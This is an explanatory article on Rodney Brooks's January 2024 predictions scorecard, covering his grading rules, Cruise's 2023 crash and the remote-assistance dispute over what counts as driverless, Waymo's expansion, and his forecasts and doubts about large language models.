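# Rodney Brooks's January 2024 predictions scorecard on Cruise, large language models and humanoid robots

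## The 2018 predictions and how Brooks grades them

Rodney Brooks is a roboticist and professor emeritus at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and artificial intelligence (AI), and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, and calls each review a Predictions Scorecard. The sixth, dated 1 January 2024, followed a year in which California suspended the driverless taxis run by Cruise, a General Motors company, and ChatGPT brought AI to politicians' attention.

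Brooks writes as an insider. He joined MIT's faculty in 1984, directed its AI laboratory from 1997 to 2003, and led the larger laboratory that succeeded it until 2007, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who blogs about technology and management. He also co-founded iRobot, which makes household cleaning robots, and Rethink Robotics, which sold robots to factories until 2018. He is now chief technology officer of Robust.AI, which makes robots for factories and warehouses, according to the Arizona Daily Star. Robust.AI reprinted his 2026 review on its blog as *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (2026), and Brooks sometimes presents its machines as the sound alternative to those he criticises. He therefore has a commercial stake in some of what he judges, including the rival robots he calls hype, though this doesn't make his forecasts wrong.

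### The post of January 2018

The original post, *My Dated Predictions* (2018), argued at length that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after it has been shown to work, and ended with three tables. Brooks sorted technologies by how much of the necessary engineering already existed. Electric cars share most of their parts with other cars, and manufacturers had spent a century on the wipers, brakes and seats. Reusable rockets likewise build on decades of work on liquid-fuelled rockets. He called both easy, meaning likely to succeed. A hyperloop, which would shoot passenger capsules through long tubes at hundreds of miles an hour, had no comparable engineering to build on. Nobody had worked out how to seal the capsules, keep the passengers alive in them, or deal with one that got stuck a hundred miles from a station.

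From this he drew a rule of thumb. If nobody has demonstrated something even in a laboratory, it is a long, long way off. If only prototypes exist, it is still a long way off. If versions of it already work at scale and the rest is gradual improvement, it may come before too long, if people want it. He admitted that his methods could be too optimistic. IPv6, the internet's newer addressing standard, was defined by 1996 and faced no technical obstacle, so by the same reasoning he would have expected it to be universal by about 2010. At the end of 2017 its share of traffic ranged from under 2% to just over 20%, depending on the kind of traffic.

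The tables have 43 rows: 18 on cars (self-driving, electric and flying), 14 on robotics and AI, and 11 on space. Brooks used three labels to date the rows.

- NET, "no earlier than", means that the event will not happen before the stated year. Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales NET 2027.
- BY means that the event will have happened by the stated year. A private company next sends people on a suborbital flight, one that reaches space without going into orbit, BY 2018. Virgin Galactic did so on 13 December 2018.
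- NIML, "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050. A regular hyperloop service between two cities is NIML.

Some predictions have both a NET and a BY date. For example, Brooks expected a major city to close a sizeable area to parking and human-driven cars no earlier than (NET) 2027 and by 2031.

Brooks made his predictions in response to other people's forecasts. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (2020), he reproduced a slide of driverless-car forecasts from carmakers, parts suppliers and ride companies that he had copied from a website on 27 March 2017. Audi had promised full autonomy by 2017 and Ford by 2021. Daimler's chairman had said in 2014 that fully autonomous vehicles could be ready by 2025, but in November 2019 the company's chief executive announced a "reality check". Brooks thought that every forecast on the slide would fail, and he has tracked them since.

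Brooks's counts of self-driving forecasts are inconsistent. In January 2024, Brooks (2024) wrote that 17 out of 17 forecasts had failed so far and six were left, which makes 23. The next, Jaguar Land Rover's, was due in 2024. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he counted 20 forecasts in total, of which 18 had fallen due and none had come true. He doesn't explain why the total changed. The number due is also inconsistent, because *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (2023) gave 2024 and 2025 as the next years on the slide, so at least 19 forecasts should have fallen due by 2026. These discrepancies don't change his finding that no forecast had come true, though that finding depends partly on what he is willing to call self-driving.

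In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (2021), Brooks also refused to accept Covid as an excuse for missed dates. He argued that people forecast too early because they underestimate what can go wrong, and that a pandemic is one of those things.

### The rules of grading

Brooks set out his rules in the first review, *Predictions Scorecard* (2019). He leaves the 2018 post unchanged, including its typing errors. For the reviews he copies its three tables and adds a fourth column of dated comments on what has happened. When a predicted year arrives, he colours it green if he was accurate, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic. By January 2023 he had coloured 14 predictions green and one red, and had just given his first blue for a missed date. A year later he deleted most of the old comments to shorten the tables and referred readers to the 2023 review for them.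 In January 2025 he added a grade he calls "hemming and hawing", mainly for robotaxis (taxis with nobody in the driver's seat).

One prediction's date has changed, although Brooks still wrote in January 2026 that he had changed nothing in the first three columns. The date for the first driverless taxi service with fixed stops and limited hours was NET 2022 in the original post and in every review up to January 2021, but it has been NET 2021 since *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (2022). This looks like a copying error. It does not affect any grade, because Brooks held in January 2022 that no such service existed yet, which is consistent with either date.

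### What a NET date can show

A NET prediction fails only if the event happens before the given date. If Brooks writes NET 2027 and the event happens in 2045, or never, he was right. A BY prediction fails if the event hasn't happened by the given date. Only nine of the 43 rows carry a BY date (one more has "2025" with no label), so on nearly all the others, a delay can't count against him.

A NET ("no earlier than") date is more informative the more confidently other people predict an earlier one. SpaceX had said that it would land cargo on Mars by 2022, and Brooks said NET 2026, so a reader in 2018 who had to choose between them learned something from his prediction. A NET date is worth little when nobody expects the event sooner, as Brooks has conceded. He had predicted that garages where cars park themselves, and freeway lanes reserved for driverless cars, would not arrive before certain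 dates. They did not, because nobody was building them, and in January 2022 Brooks asked whether he really deserved credit for that.

Brooks departs from his own definition of NET ("no earlier than") by often treating the NET year as the year in which he expects the event, then marking himself down when it is late. In January 2024, for example, he wrote that his prediction of a cargo landing on Mars had been "way too optimistic" and that he had fallen for the hype of SpaceX's chief executive, even though he had doubled the company's time frame. Yet his NET year, 2026, was still two years off, and only a landing before then could have proved him wrong. None happened, and he formally called the prediction in January 2026 because any cargo would already have had to be on its way. The ambiguity dates from 2018, when he wrote beside the prediction that he thought 2026 was optimistic, which is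 an odd way to describe a lower bound.

Brooks's grading is even more confused for electric cars, because he has described the same prediction as in danger for opposite reasons. In late 2022 electric cars made up 6% of US sales, and their numbers had grown by 68% in a year. Brooks worked out that growth of 50% a year would bring the share to 30% in 2026, which would have proved NET 2027 wrong by a year. Growth then slowed, and the share for 2023 was 7.2%. In January 2024 Brooks declared the prediction "very much at risk", because reaching 30% by 2027 would take two more doublings. But NET means "no earlier than", so the slowdown had made the prediction safer. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), with the 2025 share below 8.5%, he called NET 2027 "a solid prediction" and in the next sentence "probably wildly optimistic".

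Both descriptions make sense if the row contains two forecasts: a stated bound, which has held, and an unstated best guess, which was too early. Brooks deserves some credit for saying the guess was too early when his rules did not require it. In 2019 he introduced a paler blue for NET dates that proved correct but whose events had still not happened years later. He first used it in 2022, for the freeway lanes, but his short statement of the rules in January 2024 leaves it out. The talk of excessive optimism means that events have mostly come later than Brooks privately expected, not that he was wrong.

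One of Brooks's NET predictions failed. He had written that venture capitalists would not realize before 2021 that an investment needs more than "X + Deep Learning" (deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers). In January 2021 he decided that many of them already had, and admitted for the first time that he had been too pessimistic. This is a strange prediction to grade as wrong, since he had noted in 2018 that nobody would be able to tell when investors realized this.

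### Should he be the judge?

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a Hacker News discussion of Brooks's 2025 review, one commenter argued that anyone who wants a credible scorecard should put it on a third-party platform such as Metaculus or Manifold, where questions normally come with written conditions for settling them and many people bet on the outcome or give it a probability. Another commenter found the review self-congratulatory and thought Brooks's standard for self-driving was so broad and ambiguous that perhaps nothing could meet it.

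The complaint has some merit. Brooks predicted that the popular press would start running stories that the era of deep learning was over BY 2020. In January 2021 he wrote "So we are there", citing mainly an article in *The Economist* about AI's limits. The article was about people beginning to understand those limits, not about the end of an era, so an outside judge could well have ruled against him. He also gives no probabilities, so nobody can check whether the predictions he was surest of came true more often than the rest.

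In Brooks's defence, the wording of his predictions has been public since 2018 and he publishes a review every year, so anyone can compare them. Readers who do so can find the shifted taxi date and the contradictory remarks on electric cars. Brooks also warned at the outset that precision about such things is "almost impossible", and that he expected to spend years arguing with people who said that his events had already happened. This defence works well for predictions with a number in them, such as a share of car sales, but badly for those that depend on the meaning of a word like "driverless", because readers can check the text but must still decide whether to accept Brooks's reading of it.

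### From the January 2024 review to the end of the tables

In his January 2024 review, Brooks denied that anyone had deployed self-driving cars, after learning how often Cruise's staff intervened remotely. He marked as correct his prediction that a "next big thing" would emerge in AI, which turned out to be large language models, the text-predicting networks behind ChatGPT. He expected humanoid robots to play no significant role for at least another 25 years. He wrote that a much-publicised flying taxi flight in New York had been a slow loop over the water with empty passenger seats. Human spaceflight had "crawled on", with five crewed flights to orbit in the year. SpaceX's Falcon rockets had flown 96 times without a failure, but both flights of its much larger Starship had ended in explosions. Hyperloop One had just shut down, and Brooks marked his NIML ("not in my lifetime", meaning not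 before 2050) for hyperloop as correct 26 years early because no operating company was still working on the idea. That grade is itself a forecast, since somebody could still try again before 2050. He closed by warning of another "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding. A Los Angeles Times columnist recommended the review in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) to readers confused by the promises of technology promoters.

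In July 2026 Brooks retired the three tables because few dates were left in the coming years and many technologies had gone in directions that nobody expected in 2018. Before doing so, he graded seven predictions ahead of their dates. Six were NETs for 2027 or 2028, including the one on electric cars, and he counted all six as correct. The seventh was that suborbital tourist flights would run more than once a week, NET 2022 and BY 2026. Virgin Galactic had not flown since June 2024, and Blue Origin announced a two-year pause in January 2026. Brooks introduced this case as one in which events had guaranteed that he was correct, but some paragraphs later he wrote that he had been too optimistic. The second statement is right about the BY date, which he missed.

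Nineteen predictions remain open, five of them NIML, and none of the dated ones falls due before 2030. Brooks says he will assess each when its year comes and keep writing a review every January. He will also track five newer predictions for the decade to 2036, which describe where a field is heading without giving a year for any event. One is that the successful quantum computers will be those that imitate physical systems directly.

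## Cruise's collapse and the dispute over what counts as driverless

The dispute over Cruise bears on four of Brooks's 2018 predictions about driverless taxis, each with a NET ("no earlier than") date.

- NET 2021: a first service in a major US city, with marked pick-up and drop-off points and limits on weather and time of day.
- NET 2025: such services over larger areas in ten major US cities, using cars that people drive at other times.
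- NET 2028: such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities.
- NET 2032: a service in one major US city that picks up and drops off anywhere, even if only within a restricted area.

Brooks expected driverless taxis to use marked stops, like bus stops, in fifty cities before any could stop wherever a passenger wanted, as Uber's drivers do. Cruise and its rival Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, instead went straight to apps that work much like Uber's.

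### Brooks's rides with Cruise

General Motors (GM) bought Cruise, a San Francisco start-up, in 2016. Cruise began carrying passengers without a driver in September 2021 and charging them in June 2022, according to an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission. During 2023 Cruise and Waymo opened paid, round-the-clock services in San Francisco to people on a waiting list.

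Brooks took his first three Cruise rides in May 2022, when they were free. In *No front seat occupants; adventures in autonomous ride services*, Brooks (2022) judged the service good enough for somewhere like a large retirement community, but he did not expect to give up Uber for it. It ran only late at night and avoided the busiest districts, and one car drove 4.8 miles to reach a place 2.5 miles away. He also knew that people sometimes stepped in, because a few days earlier staff had rescued a car that got stuck at an intersection with his friend inside.

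Brooks took about three dozen more rides in 2023, half of them paid. In *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part III*, Brooks (2023) complained of waits of over twenty minutes and of rides cancelled when the car was already in sight. Cruise would not pick him up at his house and sometimes sent him two blocks away to meet the car. Pick-ups in crowded areas improved over the year.

*Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part II* (Brooks, 2023) describes his worst moment in a Cruise car, on 19 October 2023. The car braked hard in the middle of an intersection and almost stopped in the path of another car coming fast down a hill. The other car slowed, and his own moved on. Brooks thought a human driver would most likely have kept going. He guessed that Cruise's software froze whenever a collision looked imminent, so as not to hit anything while moving, but he admitted he did not know.

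Interconnects' *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI* objected to Brooks's comparison of Cruise's cars with teenagers, and argued that self-driving cars need only be good enough, not strictly better than people. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), however, had already asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a crash with a fire truck, according to InsideEVs.

### The crash of 2 October 2023

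Cruise was already in serious trouble by the time of Brooks's near-collision. On the evening of 2 October, a human-driven Nissan had hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side impact and made the car pull over. The car travelled about another 20 feet with the woman underneath, reaching 7 mph, according to the California DMV's suspension order (2023). The police considered the Nissan's driver, who had fled, most at fault.

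Cruise met with the DMV the next day. According to the order, the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, Cruise did not mention that the car moved again, and the DMV learned of this only from another agency.

Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting remembered it differently. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former Cruise employees and contractors, but no regulators. In the report that Cruise filed, the lawyers concluded that the company had probably played, or tried to play, the full 45-second video, and that a bad internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the dragging. A forensic check of the presenter's computer did not establish which video he had shown. The lawyers considered this question irrelevant. More than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before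 the meeting, and nobody told the DMV.

The lawyers did not find that Cruise set out to mislead regulators. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted giving the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video within a day of the crash, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to hide the dragging. But it left the dragging out of its written report that day and did not correct the omission in another report ten days after the crash. NHTSA had separately fined the company $1.5 million, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024).

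On 24 October 2023 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver. Its grounds, given in *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), were that the cars were unsafe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. Within days it stopped driverless operations everywhere, and it then recalled the software in 950 cars. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. In December Cruise dismissed nine senior staff and laid off 900 of its 3,800 employees.

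When Brooks published his review on 1 January 2024, Cruise was suspended but still in business. GM ended the robotaxi programme in December 2024. According to a Wall Street Journal story that Brooks (2025) quoted, GM had spent about $10 billion on it and cited growing competition and the time and cost of expanding as its reasons for stopping.

### How much help the cars needed

Brooks changed his view of Cruise because the New York Times reported on 3 November 2023 that the company had 1.5 operations workers per car, who intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. He had believed that his own rides were fully autonomous, and when a reader of his October post asked about this, he replied that there had been "no remote human in the driving loop".

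Vogt answered on the forum Hacker News within two days. He wrote that Cruise's cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time, meaning that a person elsewhere answered a query from the car or gave it a high-level instruction, without steering or braking it. He said the Times had counted the cars' requests for help, and that the software resolved many of these before anyone looked, while many others needed only a quick confirmation that it was safe to proceed. He believed the staffing figure included people who cleaned, charged and maintained the cars. Cruise later said a remote assistance session typically occurred every four to five miles, according to Gizmodo (2023), and that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*.

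The Times's rate of one request every 2.5 to 5 miles is compatible with Vogt's figure that cars need help 2–4% of the time. If a car averages 10 mph, a little below the 11 mph of Brooks's three rides in May 2022, it covers that distance in 15 to 30 minutes. Each request would then account for roughly 18 seconds (2% of 15 minutes) to 72 seconds (4% of 30 minutes) of help. Cruise's staffing ratio is also consistent with these figures, since someone responsible for 15 to 20 cars, each needing help for that share of the time, would be busy for 30% to 80% of a shift.

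Brooks at first misreported the figure, writing that people had intervened in "almost 5 percent of the rides", when Vogt had given a share of driving time. The difference is large, since Brooks's three rides in 2022 averaged 3.7 miles, and at the Times's rate a ride of that length would include about one request for help.

In his January 2024 review, Brooks wrote "THIS IS NOT DRIVERLESS" beside the NET 2021 prediction. He took "driverless" to mean that no human is involved in the actual driving, and held that without a clear statement to the contrary, one must assume that Waymo's cars were not driverless either. The distinction mattered to him because carmakers had pursued robotaxis for a decade to avoid paying drivers, yet Cruise still paid people to get its cars through their journeys. He wrote that "the hucksters beat me in this case" and was embarrassed at having been fooled, since he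 had published his predictions to help others resist hype.

### Is a car with remote help driverless?

The engineering body SAE International publishes the usual standard, J3016, which grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. A level 4 system drives itself within set limits of place and weather, without needing a human to take over. In January 2026 Brooks argued that Cruise, Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox all fell somewhat short of level 4, because their cars called on remote staff when they could not handle a situation.

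The standard does not support Brooks. Its 2021 revision distinguishes remote driving, in which a distant person steers or brakes in real time, from remote assistance, in which the person gives information or advice. A level 4 car may receive remote assistance because its own system still does all the driving. In one of the standard's examples, a remote human gives a level 4 car a new path around unexpected roadworks. This is much like Brooks's example of a typical instruction from Waymo's staff, to move into the next lane and go around a truck.

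So Cruise's cars were level 4 if Cruise described its assistants' work accurately. The October crash is evidence that it did. When regulators asked, Cruise said that remote assistance was connected as the car pulled forward and that the car had made that decision on its own. The software was driving, and it made a terrible mistake that the remote connection did not prevent. Brooks's early description of Cruise's staff as "human drivers" was therefore wrong, and by January 2025 he was describing their input as advice rather than direct control.

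His economic argument is better, but it doesn't depend on what "driverless" means. One assistant for every 15 to 20 cars would still save most of the cost of drivers, and *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* argued that frequent requests for help do not hurt commercial viability. Brooks's later reviews count more of the paid workers. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 a time for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open, and it pays people to clean the cars and plug them in. A taxi driver does all this as part of the job. Whether robotaxis are cheaper depends on the total cost of all these workers per ride, not just on the share of time spent on remote assistance.

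### The NET 2032 prediction

Brooks's NET 2021 prediction was right on even the loosest reading of "driverless", because Cruise did not carry its first passengers without a driver until September 2021. The date he first published, NET 2022, would have been wrong by a few months on that reading, unless only paid rides count. His NET 2025 prediction was also right, because Waymo operated in only three cities at the start of that year.

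The meaning of "driverless" matters a great deal for Brooks's NET 2032 prediction. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He graded the prediction "hemming and hawing" rather than wrong, using a new category for cases where something seems to have happened ahead of his date but people are still involved behind the scenes. Critics see this as changing the criteria after the fact. The Hacker News commenter who doubted that anything could satisfy Brooks's standard had a point, because the 2018 wording sets conditions for stops, weather, hours and area, but not for remote staff.

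Brooks doesn't seem to have invented the condition that no remote human be involved to rescue a failing prediction. His reply about the "driving loop" evidently predates his reading of the Times story, and in it he volunteered that no remote human had been involved, although the reader had asked only about a safety driver. He also objects that the prediction calls for arbitrary locations, like those Uber serves, whereas Waymo chooses where to stop and often drops him some way from his house. This is true, but half a block's walk is a small shortfall compared with a gap of eight years.

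Brooks weakened his own case in the summer of 2026, when he graded the fifty-city prediction early and counted services with remote assistance, though not those with a safety driver in a front seat, such as Tesla's. This was generous, because it made NET 2028 easier to disprove. He still considered the date safe, since Waymo would have to expand from about ten cities to fifty during 2027. Yet in the same post he used Waymo as an example of hemming and hawing, and wrote that he wanted to claim accuracy in such cases. If he counts remotely assisted taxis as driverless for the fifty-city prediction, he should also count them for the prediction about a single city. By that standard, NET 2032 failed in 2024, and Brooks was too pessimistic.

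### Waymo to December 2026

Waymo added Austin and Atlanta to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025, and promised to add Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in 2026. Brooks expected it to keep that promise. Waymo gave 4 million rides in 2024, or about 77,000 a week. Fortune reported in "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." (November 2026) that it was giving more than half a million a week by 18 November 2026.

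How often these cars need help is not public. Brooks, citing unnamed reports, put it at once every one to two miles in January 2025 and once every few miles a year later. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies developing self-driving vehicles for the figure, and all seven refused to give it. Tesla did disclose that its remote operators can drive a car at up to 10 mph, which is remote driving rather than remote assistance.

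In November 2025, an empty Waymo tried to squeeze past a delivery truck outside Brooks's house while a long load was sticking out of the truck. Brooks had to walk toward the car three times to force it back. It eventually turned around and left, and he inferred that somebody had sent it an instruction.

Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a person to confirm first. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, they passed more than 7,000 dark signals, but sent so many requests at once that replies fell behind, Waymo said afterwards. Stationary cars blocked intersections across the city, and Waymo paused its service. It responded by giving its software information about outages so that the cars could proceed more decisively. One person can look after many cars only if they don't all need help together, and in a power cut or an earthquake they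 will, a risk that the average rate of requests doesn't show. Vogt had described the same problem in 2023, when he wrote that Cruise overstaffed to cope with bursts of demand.

Later data give less support to Brooks's doubts about safety. In January 2025 he wrote that the claim that self-driving cars were safer than human drivers was "not holding up with real data". His examples came from Cruise and an unnamed electric-car maker, not from Waymo, whose cars he mostly felt safe in. He also pointed out that the whole industry had driven only 70 million miles, less than 1% of what Americans drive in a day. Fortune reported that Waymo alone had passed 270 million driverless miles by June 2026, and had found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is strong evidence about injuries but weaker evidence about deaths, because human drivers in the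 US average only a little over one death per 100 million miles. Brooks also said that men have followed Waymos carrying women and harassed the women when they got out, a danger that crash figures don't cover.

Freeways remain a problem for Waymo, which withdrew from them in May 2026 after several safety incidents. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

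In January 2025 Brooks also gave Waymo two years to expand fast enough, take enough business from taxis and Uber, and come close enough to profit to justify raising the enormous sums that a national service would need. If it failed, he thought, large-scale use of what he called "watered down autonomy" would be dead for a decade or two. The two years are almost up, and Waymo has clearly expanded. It also seems able to raise the money. In January 2026 Brooks noted that it was considering a stock-market listing at a valuation of around $100 billion, on revenue of about $350 million a year. It is still unclear whether Waymo is close enough to profit. Brooks expects profit to depend on how often people have to intervene, which Waymo does not disclose.

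## Large language models: a prediction claimed as correct and a warning about hype

Brooks counted large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, as a breakthrough he had forecast. In 2018 he had predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would arrive no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. He added that somebody was already working on it, that papers about it already existed, and that anything claiming the title before 2023 would come to nothing. This was riskier than most of his predictions, because he would be wrong if the breakthrough came either too early or too late.

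### The "next big thing"

Brooks had trouble recognising the breakthrough as it approached. In January 2022 he saw two or three candidates, but decided that none was completely new because they all came out of deep learning. A year later Brooks (2023) suggested neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with the older approach of programming computers to manipulate symbols that stand for things in the world. For example, a neural network might pick out the objects in a photograph, and a program with explicit rules might then reason about them. Many researchers hoped this would supply what LLMs lacked. Brooks expected short-term progress from it but doubted that it would last.

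In January 2024 Brooks wrote that it had been clear by March 2023 that LLMs were the next big thing. He identified the paper that already existed in 2018 as *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the transformer, the network design that LLMs use. He claimed to have been right about both the date and the paper, but admitted that he had been "a little lucky" with the date and "even luckier" with the paper.

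A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. These numbers pass through many layers. In each layer, a calculation called attention scores the other tokens for their relevance to the current one and mixes in information from them in proportion to their scores. In "the cup broke when it hit the floor", the numbers for "it" would take in a lot from "cup". After the last layer, the network gives every possible next token a probability. The program picks one of the likeliest, with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers used in these calculations, until it predicts real text well. Earlier language networks mostly processed a passage one word at a time, but a transformer can process a whole training passage at once, which makes it practical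 to train on enormous amounts of text.

LLMs clearly qualify as the next big thing, but it is doubtful that they are "beyond deep learning". A transformer is a neural network with many layers, so training one is deep learning by definition. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that LLMs sit on top of the same sorts of networks, with many more layers. In January 2022 he counted coming out of deep learning against a candidate, and LLMs fail by that standard. He was right only if "beyond" means something like "after deep learning's first successes". His verdict that the press had declared the era of deep learning over by 2020 also looks worse because of LLMs, since deep learning's biggest success was still to come.

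The date was close too. Brooks acknowledged that ChatGPT was in the public mind by December 2022, but held that it became the big thing only during 2023. If OpenAI had released it six months earlier, his prediction would probably have failed. He attributed his success to having noticed how long big ideas in AI usually take to emerge, but one correct prediction with a five-year window is weak evidence that they emerge at a regular pace. Predicting that a relevant paper already existed took less luck than he suggested, because almost any technique ready for wide use by 2027 would have had roots in work from before 2018.

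### The Turing test and the conversational agent

Brooks also predicted that, no earlier than 2022, the press and researchers would stop treating the Turing test and Asimov's three laws as valid measures of progress in AI. In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a person exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner and judges whether it is a human or a machine. Asimov's laws come from science fiction and require robots to protect and obey people. In January 2024 Brooks judged that his prediction had come true, because the press had largely stopped mentioning the Turing test. He didn't say whether the press had also dropped Asimov's laws.

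There was good reason to drop the Turing test. In *Three Things That LLMs Have Made Us Rethink*, Brooks quoted a 2023 online experiment in which GPT-4 passed as human in 41% of games, compared with 63% for real people. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, passed in 27%, and GPT-3.5, the LLM behind the first version of ChatGPT, in only 14%. Turing had predicted that computers would eventually fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time after five minutes. ELIZA nearly reached that mark and beat a far more capable system, so the test is a poor measure of progress.

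Brooks also predicted a conversational agent that carries long-term context and doesn't easily fall into recognisable patterns. He expected a lab demonstration no earlier than 2023 and deployed systems in 2025. In January 2024 he considered this half achieved. People could now talk to ChatGPT aloud, and he thought it avoided recognisable patterns, but it had no updatable memory beyond the recent text it was processing. In January 2026 he wrote that he had been too optimistic. He thought LLMs would need some form of episodic memory (a record of past events) and probably continuous updating of the model itself.

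Products had already partly done this. OpenAI began testing a memory for ChatGPT in February 2024, and in April 2025 it let the chatbot draw on a user's past conversations. Other companies followed, and such memories are now common in chatbots. They typically store notes or old conversations outside the network and add relevant passages to the text it processes, so the weights stay the same. This is a crude episodic memory without the continuous updating. As worded in 2018, the prediction for 2025 required only long-term context, so it was roughly right and Brooks marked himself too harshly. He now wants an agent that seems to understand people's emotions and expectations, which the original prediction did not require. His Waymo grade also depends on an added condition, but that one counts in his favour.

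### Brooks's doubts in 2023

On 28 November 2023 Brooks gave the opening keynote of MIT's Generative AI Week. He borrowed a description of LLMs as "valuable cultural tools" from Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley. He encouraged people to do good things with them, but not to believe that they put the world on the verge of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. For background, he recommended Stephen Wolfram's book on how ChatGPT works, according to MIT News' *What does the future hold for generative AI?*

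In his review five weeks later, Brooks compared talk of imminent AGI with the 2017 talk of imminent self-driving cars, which had produced many failed forecasts. He saw "initial signs" that LLMs had passed their peak of hype, and closed by warning that another AI winter "may" be just around the corner.

In *Three Things That LLMs Have Made Us Rethink*, Brooks admitted that LLMs had also undermined some of his own arguments. He had long agreed with researchers who held that human language depends on experience of the physical world, and that a program without this experience could not consistently produce humanlike language. ChatGPT produced such language consistently, at least in everyday exchanges, and Brooks did not know how to repair the argument.

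He had a similar problem with the "Chinese room", a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following written rules. Searle concluded that a computer following rules doesn't understand Chinese either. In a 2002 book, Brooks replied that the man would work so slowly that we could learn nothing from him about a computer running the same rules. ChatGPT works at the speed of conversation, so by this reasoning Brooks should have said that it understands Chinese. He still thought it didn't, and conceded that his old and new views conflicted. His candour is admirable, but his theory had implied that LLMs would work less well than they did, which is a reason to distrust his sense of where they would stop improving.

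### Four errors of forecasting

Brooks gave a fuller argument in January 2025. He blamed the excitement about AI on four errors from a longer list he had published in 2017.

- Mistaking performance for competence. Someone who can discuss an X-ray can surely also look out of the window and describe the weather. It is not safe to assume this of an AI system.
- Treating the unexplained as magic. People who don't know how something works can't see its limits. Brooks thought that even Isaac Newton would have had no idea what an iPhone could not do.
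- Assuming exponential growth. Computer chips improved exponentially because those of the 1960s used far more current than they needed to distinguish a 1 from a 0, so engineers could halve it many times. Other technologies may have no such slack.
- Expecting fast deployment. The US Air Force still flies B-52 bombers from the early 1960s and plans to keep them until at least 2040.

His main example was Watson, an IBM computer that beat champion players of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM then announced a physician's assistant based on Watson and said it might be available in as little as 18 months. When doctors and health executives asked Brooks about the future of medicine, he told them it would stay much the same. He also recalled that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would surpass them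 within five years. Brooks wrote that in 2025 the world needed more radiologists than ever.

These are good examples of mistaking performance for competence, but Watson is a poor guide to LLMs. IBM built it to answer quiz questions and had to adapt it for other fields, whereas a single LLM can translate a letter, write a program and summarise a contract.

Brooks concluded from the four errors that the world was not on the verge of eliminating coding as a job, replacing scientists with AI programs, or transforming medicine. He wrote that tasks might shift, but jobs would not go away. He also thought that making LLMs larger would probably not keep improving them as companies had hoped.

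### How his doubts have fared

AI capabilities have far exceeded Brooks's expectations. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR has found that time horizons on software tasks double within months. In January 2025, assuming that exponential growth would continue was a better guide to the next two years than Brooks's warning against that assumption, although such growth must end eventually.

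Mathematics is another example. When FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems, launched in November 2024, models solved under 2% of it, but they improved soon afterwards. Brooks's comparison with self-driving cars does not hold here, because the 2017 car forecasts failed one after another, whereas LLMs kept improving after he had doubted that they would.

No AI winter had come by December 2026. Brooks had written only that a winter "may" be near, so he wasn't strictly wrong, but anyone who took his advice to prepare for one has been waiting almost three years. He was wrong about hype by his own account, because in January 2026 he wrote that it was at its peak and was the craziest he had seen in 50 years.

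A crash could still come. In the same review, Brooks doubted that the next decade's results would pay back the massive investments in AI and robotics. He said that training a new LLM already costs billions of dollars, and that companies will struggle to afford this if investors lose patience before the profits arrive.

Brooks's views on deployment are harder to test. Brooks (2026) argued in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that software typically takes 20 years or more to scale up, and that technologies have needed over 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the world's economy. For example, development of Linux, a free operating system, began in 1991, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. LLMs have spread much faster. However, a company can buy access to an LLM long before it reorganises its work around one, so rapid sales don't refute Brooks's claim about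 the economy.

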